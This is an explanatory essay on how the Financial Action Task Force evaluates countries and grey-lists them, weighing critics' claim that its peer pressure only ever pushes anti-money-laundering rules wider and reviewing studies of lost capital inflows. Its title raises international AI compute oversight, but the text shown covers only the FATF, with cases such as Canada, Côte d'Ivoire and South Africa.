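# FATF peer evaluation and grey-listing, and whether international compute oversight would escalate in the same way

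## The Financial Action Task Force and its mutual evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets the international standard for combating money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its member governments review one another against that standard in mutual evaluations, and the FATF publishes the names of countries that fall badly short. Critics say this pushes states to keep adding rules, regardless of what the rules cost or achieve in the country that adopts them. The criticism is also relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for international oversight of AI computing power use the FATF as their model.

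Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend it openly. A drug trafficker cannot buy an apartment block with banknotes without someone asking questions. He might instead pass the notes through a restaurant's tills, deposit the takings in a bank, and send the money through companies in two or three countries until it returns to him disguised as a loan. In Canada, laundered money comes mainly from drug trafficking, fraud, commercial trade fraud and tax crimes, according to FATF findings summarised in CityNews' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026).

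Governments fight money laundering largely by requiring banks and other businesses to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments to the authorities. A single government can impose those duties only at home. If another country does not impose them, launderers can move their money there, investigators run into bank secrecy when they try to follow it, and the strict country's banks complain that they are losing business to lax competitors. Governments therefore had reason to want a common standard, and the illegal drug trade made the need urgent in the late 1980s. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the FATF in 1989, and the FATF published 40 Recommendations in 1990.

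The FATF has rewritten its Recommendations several times, but there are still 40. It asks countries, among other things, to make money laundering a crime, to have banks identify their customers, to run a financial intelligence unit (an office that collects and analyses reports of suspicious transactions) and to help foreign prosecutors.

### Members, regional bodies and the plenary

The FATF has no founding treaty, and its Recommendations become legally binding only when a country writes them into its own legislation. It has about 40 members, most of them governments of large or financially important economies. Russia is a member, but the FATF (2026) confirmed after its June meeting that Russia remains suspended.

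Nine regional bodies, including the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group (ESAAMLG), extend the same standard to the rest of the world. The FATF says more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations through these bodies, and it calls the whole arrangement its Global Network.

The regional bodies evaluate their own members, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also carry out some evaluations. Under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, all of them should in principle use procedures the same as or similar to the FATF's. When the FATF changed its rules in 2022, ESAAMLG (2025) revised its procedures to match.

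The FATF makes its decisions by consensus at its plenary, where delegations from the member governments meet three times a year. A president from one of the members chairs the plenary. Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom began a two-year term as president in July 2026. A secretariat in Paris supports the FATF's work.

### How an evaluation runs

The current round of evaluations began in 2024. Under the FATF (2022) procedures, as amended in June 2026, it runs on a six-year cycle, and the plenary decides the order in which countries are evaluated based on the age of their last report, their level of risk, and the size of their economy and financial sector. The October 2024 text of those procedures, FATF (2024), lists the steps.

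An evaluation begins with the country's own submissions, and the country bears the burden of proof throughout. At least seven months before the assessors arrive, officials send an explanation of the country's money-laundering risks and answers to a questionnaire on every Recommendation where the law or the standard has changed since the last review. About three months later, they send a second submission on how well the system works, with statistics and case studies. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks other governments about their experience of co-operating with the country. For a report due at a June plenary, the assessors apply the standard as it stood on 1 March of the previous year and leave later changes to it for the follow-up.

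The assessors are usually five or six officials, mainly from other FATF members, including at least one legal, one financial and one law-enforcement specialist. They begin with a scoping note, a short paper naming the areas that deserve more or less attention. They try to agree on it with the country but make the final decision themselves. Before the visit, they send the country two drafts of their legal analysis, the second with provisional ratings. The two sides have therefore argued over most of the legal questions in writing before they meet, so the visit is mainly about whether the system works in practice.

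A typical visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten for meetings, with most of the rest for drafting. The assessors can ask to meet banks and other private businesses without a government official in the room. They give credit only for laws in force by the end of the visit. They may mention a pending bill in the report, but it cannot raise a rating, which presumably gives governments a reason to hurry legislation through before the visit ends.

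Canada's FATF evaluation, the country's first since 2016, shows the scale of these reviews. The assessment took 14 months, CityNews reported, and included a three-week visit in November 2025. During the visit, representatives of six FATF members and one regional body held over 80 sessions with roughly 700 people from government and business, according to *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

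At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary takes up the report. Under the FATF's procedures, the assessors have about five weeks to finish a first draft, and the country has four weeks to answer it. A second draft goes to the country and to outside reviewers, normally three, from countries other than the assessors' own. The reviewers check whether the evidence supports the ratings and whether the FATF has decided similar cases differently. They can only comment, and the assessors decide what to change. At least nine weeks before the plenary, the assessors and the country meet face to face to settle what they can.

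Every member gets the draft six weeks before the plenary and has two weeks to object in writing. The co-chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group, the working group that prepares these debates, then reduce the open disagreements to a list of usually five issues, and never more than seven. The plenary therefore debates only a small part of the report it adopts. Outsiders see none of this during the process. Canada's finance ministry told reporters that details of the country's review were confidential and that there would be no results until June 2026, according to The Express Tribune.

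The plenary of 17–19 June 2026 adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye. After adoption, the wider Global Network gets a chance to check a report for quality and consistency before the FATF publishes it. The FATF published Canada's on 29 September. It is 400 pages long by McCarthy Tétrault's count, although the FATF advises assessors to keep a report to 100 pages or less, with a technical annex of up to 60.

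### Two sets of grades

Each report contains two kinds of rating. The first, technical compliance, covers the laws, institutions and powers that the 40 Recommendations require. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), a country is compliant with a Recommendation if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if its shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major.

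The second kind concerns effectiveness. Assessors grade the country on 11 Immediate Outcomes, which are results that a working system should produce, such as supervisors making banks follow the rules. The grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. "Substantial" means the country achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements. "Moderate" means it achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements.

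FATF's country page, *Canada*, lists the country as compliant with 16 Recommendations, largely compliant with 20 and partially compliant with four. One of those four is Recommendation 24, on knowing who really owns and controls companies. The federal government and Québec have set up registers of owners, but other provinces lag behind. For effectiveness, Canada has six substantial ratings and five moderate ones.

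A country's grades on the two scales can differ on the same subject. Canada is fully compliant with Recommendation 3, which requires a proper criminal offence of money laundering, but its grade is only moderate on Immediate Outcome 7, which covers whether the country investigates and prosecutes launderers. A review of statutes alone would have missed this gap. Canada's prosecutors have a sensible enough reason for not using the offence much. Legal 500 reports the assessors' explanation that prosecutors often withdraw the laundering charge to secure a conviction for the underlying crime, which carries the higher penalty.

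When a country receives weak grades, the assessors draw up a list of Key Recommended Actions, the reforms they consider most urgent, and the country normally has three years to carry them out. Canada received 12 of these actions. The FATF's procedures attach them mainly to outcomes graded moderate or low, and each outcome should normally have no more than two or three. A poor legal rating can also lead to an action by itself for six basic Recommendations, including those on customer checks and on reporting suspicious transactions.

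### What follows a report

According to the FATF's procedures, the next stage, follow-up, is partly intended to "apply sufficient peer pressure and accountability". A country's ratings place it on one of three tracks, which determines how much pressure it faces. A short FATF guide from April 2022 compares the tracks.

Regular follow-up is the lightest form. The country reports on its progress three years after the plenary adopts its evaluation, and otherwise waits for the next round of evaluations.

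Countries that need major improvements are placed in enhanced follow-up. They also report after three years, but experts from other governments analyse their reports and judge whether they have done what they were told to do. A country can spend years in enhanced follow-up without appearing on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, although the two are easily confused.

The FATF refers countries that need fundamental improvements to its International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG). After an observation period of about a year, the group reviews their progress and can propose that the plenary put them on the grey list.

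A country on one of the milder tracks automatically faces further measures if it has not dealt with its deficiencies after three years. Under the FATF (2022) procedures, these may include a public statement of the FATF's concerns.

Canada has been on two of the three follow-up tracks. Its 2016 report rated it non-compliant on five Recommendations and partially compliant on six, and it went into enhanced follow-up. The FATF (2021) raised several of those ratings after Canada changed its rules. The rating on politically exposed persons (senior officials and others whose position makes bribery a risk) rose from non-compliant to largely compliant. McCarthy Tétrault describes Canada's regular follow-up in 2026 as an upgrade from 2016. That is correct if only the two evaluations are compared, but AMLP Forum, a site for compliance professionals, had already reported Canada's move to regular follow-up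 after the re-rating. The 2026 result kept Canada on the lightest track, even though the federal anti-money-laundering law still does not cover its lawyers.

### Who writes, grades and decides

The FATF plenary sets the standard, approves the evaluations of countries against it and decides which countries to penalize by grey-listing them. Over three days in June 2026, it amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions against terrorists would not block humanitarian aid, adopted the evaluations of Canada and Türkiye, removed Algeria and Namibia from the grey list and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq (FATF, 2026).

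FATF members also do the grading themselves. Each must supply a minimum number of assessors, reviewers and other experts, which the FATF calculates by formula. A government that has not supplied its share by the end of the round, in June 2031, will have to pay for the shortfall, and the plenary can suspend a member for serious or continuous failure to meet its basic commitments. The United Kingdom and Australia were among the members that sent people to Canada for its evaluation, and Canada must do the same for other members.

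There are some checks on this. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and the outside reviewers see the evidence as well as the draft. Organizations outside the membership lead some evaluations, as the IMF did for the evaluation of Austria that the FATF (2026) adopted in February. But an IMF team applies the FATF's standard and methodology, and its report goes to the FATF's plenary for adoption like any other.

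"Peer review" is a fair description for the 40 or so members, because each government that judges will in turn be judged by the others under rules it helped to write. It fits the remaining 160 or more jurisdictions less well. Their experts can join the regional sub-groups that do the ICRG's analysis, and each sub-group has one co-chair from the regional bodies, but the sub-groups only make recommendations. The ICRG discusses these, and the FATF plenary decides. The FATF's procedures say that the ICRG process "remains an FATF-led process" even though it applies to the whole network. None of the four countries that joined or left the grey list in June 2026 is a member of the FATF.

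## What one-directional pressure means

One-directional pressure is outside pressure that rewards a state for adding rules and penalises it for removing them, regardless of what the rules cost or achieve there. Suppose a country makes its estate agents check the identity of every buyer, and foreign evaluators raise its grade. The government later concludes that the checks have caught nobody and repeals them, and the grade falls. The pressure is one-directional if the evaluators would have given the same two grades even had the checks caught hundreds of launderers.

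### Harmonisation, catching up and new purposes

Harmonisation makes the rules of different states more alike, and it can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) measure the degree of convergence by how far the spread between countries narrows, and its direction by whether the average becomes stricter or laxer. If three countries score 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of strictness and all move to 5, their rules have converged but the average is still 5, because the strict country loosened its rules as much as the lax one tightened them. One-directional pressure would not have pushed the strict country to loosen its rules.

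Catching up to a fixed standard is harder to distinguish from one-directional pressure. Suppose the standard is fixed at 8 and a country starts at 2. While it is below 8, its government gets better grades for adding rules and worse ones for removing them, and nobody asks about the cost, which fits the definition. But the demand for more rules ends at 8. Critics could complain that 8 was the wrong level, but they could say the pressure kept growing only if the target moved to 9 as the country reached 8.

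States can also use old powers for new purposes. A financial intelligence unit set up to find drug money can start looking for terrorists' money without imposing any new duty on the banks that report to it. A law can also expand without a change of purpose, as would happen if Canada's parliament brought lawyers under the federal law. Governments often use a new purpose to justify a new rule, so the two tend to arrive together, but evidence of one doesn't show that the other has occurred.

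A rule is "broader" here if it covers more people or more transactions, or imposes more duties on them. Holzinger and Knill warn that the direction of a change is measurable only where policies come in degrees, and that people may disagree about which end is the top. Counting new laws can also get the direction wrong. For example, the FATF's amendment of June 2026 keeps terrorism sanctions from blocking humanitarian aid. Some countries may have to pass new legal text to comply, and anyone counting new laws would record that as growth, even though the text narrows what the sanctions forbid.

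### The argument in five premises

Critics of the FATF seldom set out their case step by step. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. The body grades states against a detailed standard that it also writes.
2. Low grades bring outside penalties larger than the cost of complying.
3. The body revises the standard upward more than downward, and the revisions bind states that it has already graded.
4. No step in the process weighs a rule's local cost against its local benefit.
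5. The body marks down a state that relaxes a rule.

The conclusion is that states adopt broader and broader rules, whatever the local balance of costs and benefits.

Premise 1 is plainly true of the FATF, whose plenary does both. The other four are open to dispute, and each has a different role in the argument.

The penalties in premise 2 turn advice into pressure. Suppose a rule costs a country 10 units a year and brings it 4 units of benefit. The country loses 6 by adopting the rule, so its government will adopt it only if it expects a penalty of more than 6 for refusing. Since the government acts on what it expects, a penalty it only fears works as well as a real one. Because grades cover a whole system, a country can sometimes skip a rule it dislikes and make up for it elsewhere, as Canada has done by exempting its lawyers.

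Without the upward revisions in premise 3, the argument would show only that countries catch up to an existing standard. Premise 5 is needed to rule out backsliding. If a government could relax a rule without consequences, it could pass a law before the assessors' visit and repeal it after they left.

The words "whatever the local balance" come from premise 4. The FATF's effectiveness grades do not compare results with costs, and a country could catch many launderers while spending far more than the results justify. The most likely counterexample in the FATF's standard is the risk-based approach, the principle that controls should be stricter where risk is higher and simpler where it is lower. If that principle, or anything else in the process, filtered out rules that cost more than they were worth, states might still add rules for decades, but critics would have much less to object to.

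### Other reasons why rules spread and stay

The political scientist J. C. Sharman attributes the spread of anti-money-laundering laws among developing countries to coercion, imitation and competition. Of these, only coercion fits premise 2 neatly.

Coercion includes more than the threat of a blacklist. Holzinger and Knill note that it usually takes the form of an exchange, in which a country adopts a policy in return for a loan from an international institution. Development agencies have also pressed poor countries to pass anti-money-laundering laws, arguing that the laws help development. Williams (2008) found very little evidence that money laundering affects growth in these countries, and he attributes the agencies' interest to the aims of the Western states behind them. If he is right, the laws may bring little local benefit to many of the countries that came under the most pressure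 to pass them.

Imitation, in which governments copy a law because respectable governments have it, needs no threat. Sharman gives it great weight in *The Money Laundry* (2011), where he calls such policy "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have". The trade publication WealthBriefing quotes the passage in its review.

Competition means that a financial centre adopts the rules because a rival has done so and might attract banks and investors who care about their reputation. The more familiar worry is that competition will lead states to cut their rules to attract business. Both can happen, and in finance the direction depends partly on which customers a country wants. A pension fund may prefer a centre with a clean record, while a drug trafficker wants one that does not check where money comes from.

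The argument's conclusion could be true even if premise 2 were false, because states might adopt broader rules mostly by copying one another. In that case, milder penalties would change little.

The critics also say that the rules, once adopted, never go away. The best-known account of why government powers outlast the crises that prompted them comes from the American economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, describes it in five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace until a crisis strikes. It then expands as the public demands action, reaches a peak, and shrinks only part of the way back. From then on it grows along a higher path than it would have followed without the crisis. The gap between the two paths is the ratchet effect.

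Higgs argues that the gap lasts because some people profit from the new arrangements and defend them, the partial retreat reassures everyone else that their freedoms are safe, and the young have never known anything different. He also distinguishes the scale of government, such as its budget or staff, from its scope, the range of things it has power to do. An agency with a small budget can have sweeping powers. The distinction is useful for assessing the FATF because the number of its Recommendations, which hasn't changed, doesn't show how much each one now requires.

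Higgs's ratchet depends on a crisis and a public already inclined to look to government for the answer, while the grading in the five-premise argument requires neither and continues on a timetable even in quiet years. The two could also work together if a terrorist attack led governments to widen the standard and the evaluations then spread the wider version and kept it in place.

Growth in government after a crisis is weak evidence that the crisis caused it. This is a serious objection to Higgs, and it applies to the FATF's critics as well. By conventional measures the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute's summary of his book. But the economist Tyler Cowen, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, and still ended up with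 one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Similarly, a country whose rules have grown through three rounds of evaluation might have written many of them without any evaluators.

### Three hard cases

If a state would have passed the law anyway, the pressure has changed nothing, and the new law should not count as evidence for the critics' conclusion. Holzinger and Knill use the term "independent problem-solving" for cases like this, in which countries face the same problem and separately arrive at similar answers. The pressure could still have an effect later, if the government comes to regret the law and keeps it only because it fears a bad grade.

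Often the government wants the law but its voters or parliament do not. Holzinger and Knill observe that outside imposition can then help a government introduce a policy that its citizens dislike. This pressure should count as effective even though the government wanted the law, because the law would have failed without it. It also means that an official's complaint about being forced by the FATF is weak evidence that he was.

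A state that passes the law but never enforces it has a broader law without broader control over money. Holzinger and Knill separate what governments adopt from what their policies achieve, and warn that adoption is a poor guide to implementation. An unenforced law may cost the country 2 instead of 10 and bring it no benefit. Even a small penalty is then enough to get the state to pass the law, but the harm that critics complain of is also smaller.

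A body that graded only the texts of laws would reward this state as much as one that enforced its laws. The FATF also rates effectiveness, partly to prevent this, so it does consider what rules achieve. But the pressure would still run one way if assessors always responded to a failing rule by asking for more enforcement and never by letting the country drop it.

The hardest case is a state whose lax rules harm others. Suppose the earlier rule, with a local cost of 10 and a local benefit of 4, also saves other countries 8 because their criminals lose a place to hide money. The total benefit is then 12, which exceeds the cost, so the rule is worth having. If it saves other countries only 3, the total benefit is 7 and the rule isn't worth having. Either way, the state itself loses 6 by adopting the rule, so it would refuse if left alone, and a penalty of 15 would make it adopt the rule.

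Overriding the local balance is therefore no fault in itself, and sometimes it is the whole point of having an international standard. The fault would be never checking the total. Premise 4 as it stands is too weak to support the critics' complaint, because a body could ignore each country's own balance and still have good evidence that its rules were worth their cost to the world as a whole. (Whether it is fair to threaten the state into bearing a loss of 6, when the countries that gain 8 could afford to compensate it, is a separate question.)

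Some states do have a motive to be lax at others' expense. Rawlings and Unger (2005), in *Competing for Criminal Money*, show in a model that a country can raise its national output by attracting criminal money. Gnutzmann, McCarthy and Unger (2008), in *Dancing with the Devil*, add differences in size. In their model each country decides how much laundering to allow. It earns the fees on the laundering it hosts, but it suffers only its own share of the crime that laundering makes possible worldwide, and that share is proportional to its population. Country *i* does best by allowing

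*qᵢ = (a − c·sᵢ − Q₋ᵢ) / 2*

where *a* is the highest fee that criminals would pay, *c* is the social cost of each unit of crime, *sᵢ* is the country's share of world population, and *Q₋ᵢ* is the laundering that all other countries allow.

If *a* is 100, *c* is 50, and the world consists of one country with 80% of the people and one with 20%, the large country allows 10 units of laundering and the small one 40. At the resulting fee of 50 a unit, the small country earns 2,000 and bears crime costs of 500, while the large one earns 500 and bears 2,000. The large country is therefore the one that would want an international standard.

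Under the same formula, enforcement against the small country alone may bring smaller benefits than expected. If outsiders force the small country to stop laundering altogether, the large country's best choice rises from 10 units to 30, because fees have gone up. World laundering falls only from 50 units to 30, since half of what the small country gave up has moved to the large one. A saving to other countries that looks like 8 could in practice be nearer 3.

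Gnutzmann and colleagues did not test their model statistically, and real governments of large countries may be less calculating about welcoming dirty money than the model assumes. They also note that large economies probably launder far more than small islands do, though mostly unintentionally, because their financial systems are so big and complicated. Still, the model shows that the harm to others depends on how much foreign criminal money a country would attract and where that money would go instead. The same rule could save foreigners 8 when an offshore banking centre adopts it, and 3 or nothing when a country whose banks have hardly any foreign customers does.

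## Grey-listing and what it costs a country

The critics' second premise is that low grades bring penalties larger than the cost of complying. The best-known penalty is grey-listing. Any harm from it has to come from how banks, investors and other governments react, because the FATF does not fine listed countries or ask anyone to stop trading with them.

### The first list, 2000–2006

The FATF began naming countries in 2000, with a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" that it kept until 2006. De Koker (2024) argues in *FATF greylisting* that this "naming and shaming" and the mutual evaluations, whose methodology dates from 2002, gave the FATF a firm basis for spreading its standard almost worldwide.

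The first list may have done little economic damage. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reports that Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. If De Koker and Kudrle are both right, governments tightened their laws under pressure from a list that seldom did measurable harm. They may have feared worse harm, but many also had other reasons to pass such laws after the attacks of September 2001.

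The FATF's current lists grew out of that campaign. Until 2016 the grey list included some countries that had not committed to fixing their problems. Since then it has included only countries that have agreed to an action plan.

### How a country gets onto the list

Under the October 2024 text of the FATF procedures, which the FATF amended again in June 2026, the plenary refers a country to the ICRG if its evaluation shows any one of the following:

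- ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations (the previous round required 20);
- such ratings on three or more of the six basic Recommendations, which cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate grades on nine or more of the 11 Immediate Outcomes, including at least two low ones;
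- low grades on six or more Immediate Outcomes.

Canada's 2026 results are far from these thresholds, which poor countries reach easily. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF president Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low grade. That works out at about nine low grades out of 11, and six are enough to meet a threshold. FATF members rejected a proposal to refer any member with even one low grade, a rule that would have applied to the United States in 2016.

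A country can also enter the process without a bad report. Any delegation to the FATF or a regional body can nominate it, as the United States did with Pakistan. The FATF listed Pakistan in 2018 and removed it in 2022. Countries that stay outside the network or delay publishing their evaluations also face review.

Reaching a threshold does not guarantee an active review. The ICRG prioritizes FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (except those with two banks or fewer), and countries with more than $10 billion (previously $5 billion) of broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Other countries go into a pool, where the body that evaluated them follows their progress, but the ICRG can call them up for review at any time.

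These rules should change which countries are listed. De Koker counted 12 countries from sub-Saharan Africa among the 21 on the list in February 2024. A year later, the region still made up more than half of the list, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), although by then the FATF had also added Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco. FATF (2024) said the new priorities could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

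The FATF has described its exception for least developed countries in two ways. Under its announcement, such a country avoids priority review unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under the procedures, a least developed country with more than $10 billion of broad money goes into the pool only if the ICRG agrees that it does *not* pose a significant risk. These bodies decide by consensus, so if delegates disagreed about the risk, the country would avoid priority review under the announcement but not under the procedures.

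### The observation year and the action plan

A country under active review first gets an observation period, normally 12 months or, for least developed countries, two years, to work through its Key Recommended Actions. For an FATF member, the period starts when the plenary adopts its evaluation. One of the ICRG's four regional Joint Groups then reviews the country's progress. If the country has fully or largely completed the actions, it leaves the process without being grey-listed. De Koker says only a few countries have managed this in a year, and proposes adding six or 12 months or setting a period to suit each country.

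If the country has not done enough, the Joint Group writes an action plan with deadlines. The plan carries over the unfinished actions, but the group may add, amend or remove some based on the country's progress and any change in its risks. The FATF then asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the country has agreed to the plan and the plenary has adopted it, the FATF puts the country on the grey list.

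If a country refuses to agree to a plan, the FATF issues a separate statement asking its members to have their banks apply extra checks to business with that country. If the country still does not co-operate, the FATF can call for countermeasures, which go beyond extra checks. Countries that agree to a plan and then fall badly behind face the same two steps. These are the black-list stages, so most governments have good reason to accept the plan.

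### Getting off the list

A listed country reports to its Joint Group at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it misses the deadlines for most of its actions. About a year after the country makes its political commitment, the ICRG judges its overall progress. Once the country has completed its action plan, a team of at least five visits it, normally for two days, and meets a minister, officials and private businesses. The team checks that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. The plenary can then remove the country from the list by consensus.

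Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the grey list, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, found on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially completed its action plan, and removed it on 30 October 2026 after an on-site visit. De Koker complained in 2024 that action plans increasingly demanded a "sustained" increase in things like investigations. He thought this would keep a country on the list for at least three years, which was too pessimistic in Côte d'Ivoire's case.

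The FATF decides by consensus, so when delegates disagree, the status quo stands. For a country already under review, that means more review, and a few dissenting governments can keep it on the list after most others think it has done enough. The consensus rule also protects countries, because the FATF can't adopt a public statement that names one without it.

### Why a list without sanctions has effects

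In its grey-list statement, the FATF stresses that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures", which are extra checks such as asking a customer where their money came from. It also warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers. But De Koker points out that the FATF presents the list as information for other countries to use in their own risk analysis, even though every listed country has promised reforms and is working on them.

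Some governments have given the list legal force. De Koker writes that in January 2024 the United Kingdom changed its rules so that every country on either FATF list automatically counted as high-risk, which required British firms to apply extra checks. The European Union keeps its own list with similar consequences. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted to keep the United Arab Emirates on it, two months after the FATF had removed the country from the grey list. American law is looser. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that listing does not by itself require US banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country, although separate rules require them for certain accounts held by foreign banks.

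Banks often react to a grey-listing even where no law requires it. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated compliance systems and typically update them only when the FATF publishes its decision. A worse rating can lead to closer monitoring of payments, lower lending limits or the end of a correspondent relationship, in which a bank in a small country holds an account at a large foreign bank so that its customers can send and receive dollars or euros. If the smaller bank loses the account and cannot find another, importers struggle to pay their suppliers.

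If a large bank earns $50,000 a year from such an account and the extra checks cost $80,000, the bank loses $30,000 a year by keeping it, even if it is confident that the customer is honest. Closing the account is a case of de-risking. Investors face a similar choice, and those who know little about a small country's banks may use the list as a rule of thumb. Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls the combined effect "market enforcement", because banks and investors impose the penalty that the FATF does not. Banks in the listed country then have a reason to lobby their government for the reforms the FATF wants.

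De Koker doubts that the FATF needs the grey list for this. The black list would remain as a threat, and banks could still judge a country by its evaluation report, which comes out long before any listing. But he may underestimate what the grey list adds. If banks wait for the FATF's official decision before changing their ratings, as Lagarda and Verastegui describe, removing the grey list would spare countries some harm but also weaken the pressure on them.

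### How much foreign capital listed countries lose

Early studies of the effect gave mixed results. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) used annual data on 126 countries, 29 of which had been on the list, and found no consistent effect on net bank flows. Money flowed out of listed countries faster, but inflows did not change significantly. Annual figures can hide a sharp fall that lasts only a few months. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used monthly records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number they sent did not change consistently. Morse (2019) found a fall of about 15–16% in bank inflows, but her sample for that test had only 39 countries, ten of them listed.

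Morse also looked at legislation, which is closer to the critics' complaint, and reported that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. This supports the claim that listing makes governments pass laws, though those laws may change little in practice. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance that still have economic costs.

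Kida and Paetzold's own estimate, in a working paper for the IMF, is the largest. They found that capital inflows fall by 7.55% of GDP when the FATF lists a country, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Capital inflows include foreign direct investment, foreigners' purchases of shares and bonds, and foreign loans. The main analysis used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. The FATF had listed 28 of them. Their basic equation is

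*yᵢₜ = α·dᵢₜ + β·xᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ*

where *yᵢₜ* is the capital flowing into country *i* in quarter *t* as a share of GDP, *dᵢₜ* is 1 around the time of a listing and 0 otherwise, *xᵢₜ* stands for everything else that might move capital, *μᵢ* captures lasting differences between countries, and *εᵢₜ* is what the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of listing is *α*.

Choosing what to put in *x* is difficult because investors also respond to US interest rates, commodity prices and a country's growth prospects, and some of these may be worse in countries that end up on the list. Kida and Paetzold chose from 2,842 candidate variables using lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that contribute little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts listing, then put both sets of variables into an ordinary regression. Running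 it only on inflows could have left out a variable that modestly affected inflows but was closely tied to listing.

Their controls include each country's credit rating a year earlier. If a listing led a rating agency to downgrade the country and the downgrade frightened investors, the estimate would include the resulting loss in the effect of listing.

The headline figure is a fall in foreign capital inflows, not in GDP, and it compares quarterly inflows with quarterly GDP. An economy that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion in a quarter, so by this estimate it would receive about $1.9 billion less foreign capital in a quarter around the listing. Kida and Paetzold mistakenly say the confidence interval means that most countries experience a decline within that range. The interval describes uncertainty about the average decline, and individual countries can fall well outside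 it.

The paper's estimate of the effect depends heavily on how a listing is defined. Counting only the quarter of the announcement and one quarter on either side lowers the estimate from 7.55% of GDP to 4.8%, while counting four quarters on either side raises it to 8.2%. Separate estimates for direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows add up to 9.5%, well above the estimate for the total. Observations of a listing make up only about 0.7% of the data. The effect stayed negative and statistically significant in all the paper's checks, so its direction is more certain than its size. In a simpler comparison of the quarters around a listing, inflows recovered after the initial drop.

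Lagarda and Verastegui, in a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, studied more listings and found a smaller effect. Their data extend to 2024 and cover 86 countries, 45 of which were listed at some point. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For the economy producing $100 billion a year, that is $325–650 million in a quarter, between a sixth and a third of the loss in the 2021 paper. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

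They also compared inflows just before and just after the FATF published each decision, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Investors had usually had many months to read the evaluation report by then, so the drop suggests that the listing itself reduces inflows. This is evidence against De Koker's view that markets would apply much the same pressure without it. But because most of the data are quarterly, the test cannot fully separate the effect of a listing from that of other events in the same quarter.

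The newer range is the better guide because it draws on more listings and the comparison at the publication date gives figures close to its lower end. However, it covers only recorded flows through formal channels. Some of the missing money may still arrive through informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency, which would make the real loss smaller and the money harder for the authorities to trace.

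Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40–70% after delisting, probably because rebuilding a relationship with a foreign bank takes longer than ending one. US banks do not have to act quickly after a delisting, and The National Law Review advises them to reassess their risks rather than automatically relax controls for every customer connected to the country. This slow recovery gives governments that have never been listed another reason to stay off the list.

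A fall in capital inflows is also larger than the resulting loss of income. Foreign investors expect a return, so a country that misses out on $500 million of investment also avoids paying that return. If each dollar invested would have earned the country three cents a year after those payments, the country loses $15 million a year. Neither paper compares this kind of loss with what a country spends on complying, so neither can establish premise 2 as the critics state it, but both show that governments have real reason to fear grey-listing.

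### South Africa

Much of the pressure on a country can come before it is listed, as South Africa's case shows. The FATF adopted its evaluation of the country in June 2021, with 67 recommended actions. The government began working on them and in December 2022 enacted two statutes, one amending the country's terrorism law and the other amending five laws, including those on companies, trusts and non-profit organisations. The FATF still listed South Africa in February 2023, while praising its "significant progress".

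De Koker stresses that only eight strategic deficiencies remained of the original 67 actions, but this comparison overstates the progress, because a strategic deficiency is a broad problem that can take several actions to fix. South Africa's action plan broke the eight down into 22 items. Even so, South Africa's laws were clearly stronger in February 2023 than in June 2021. If the aim was to protect foreign banks from risk, as defenders of these lists often say, the FATF should have warned them in 2021.

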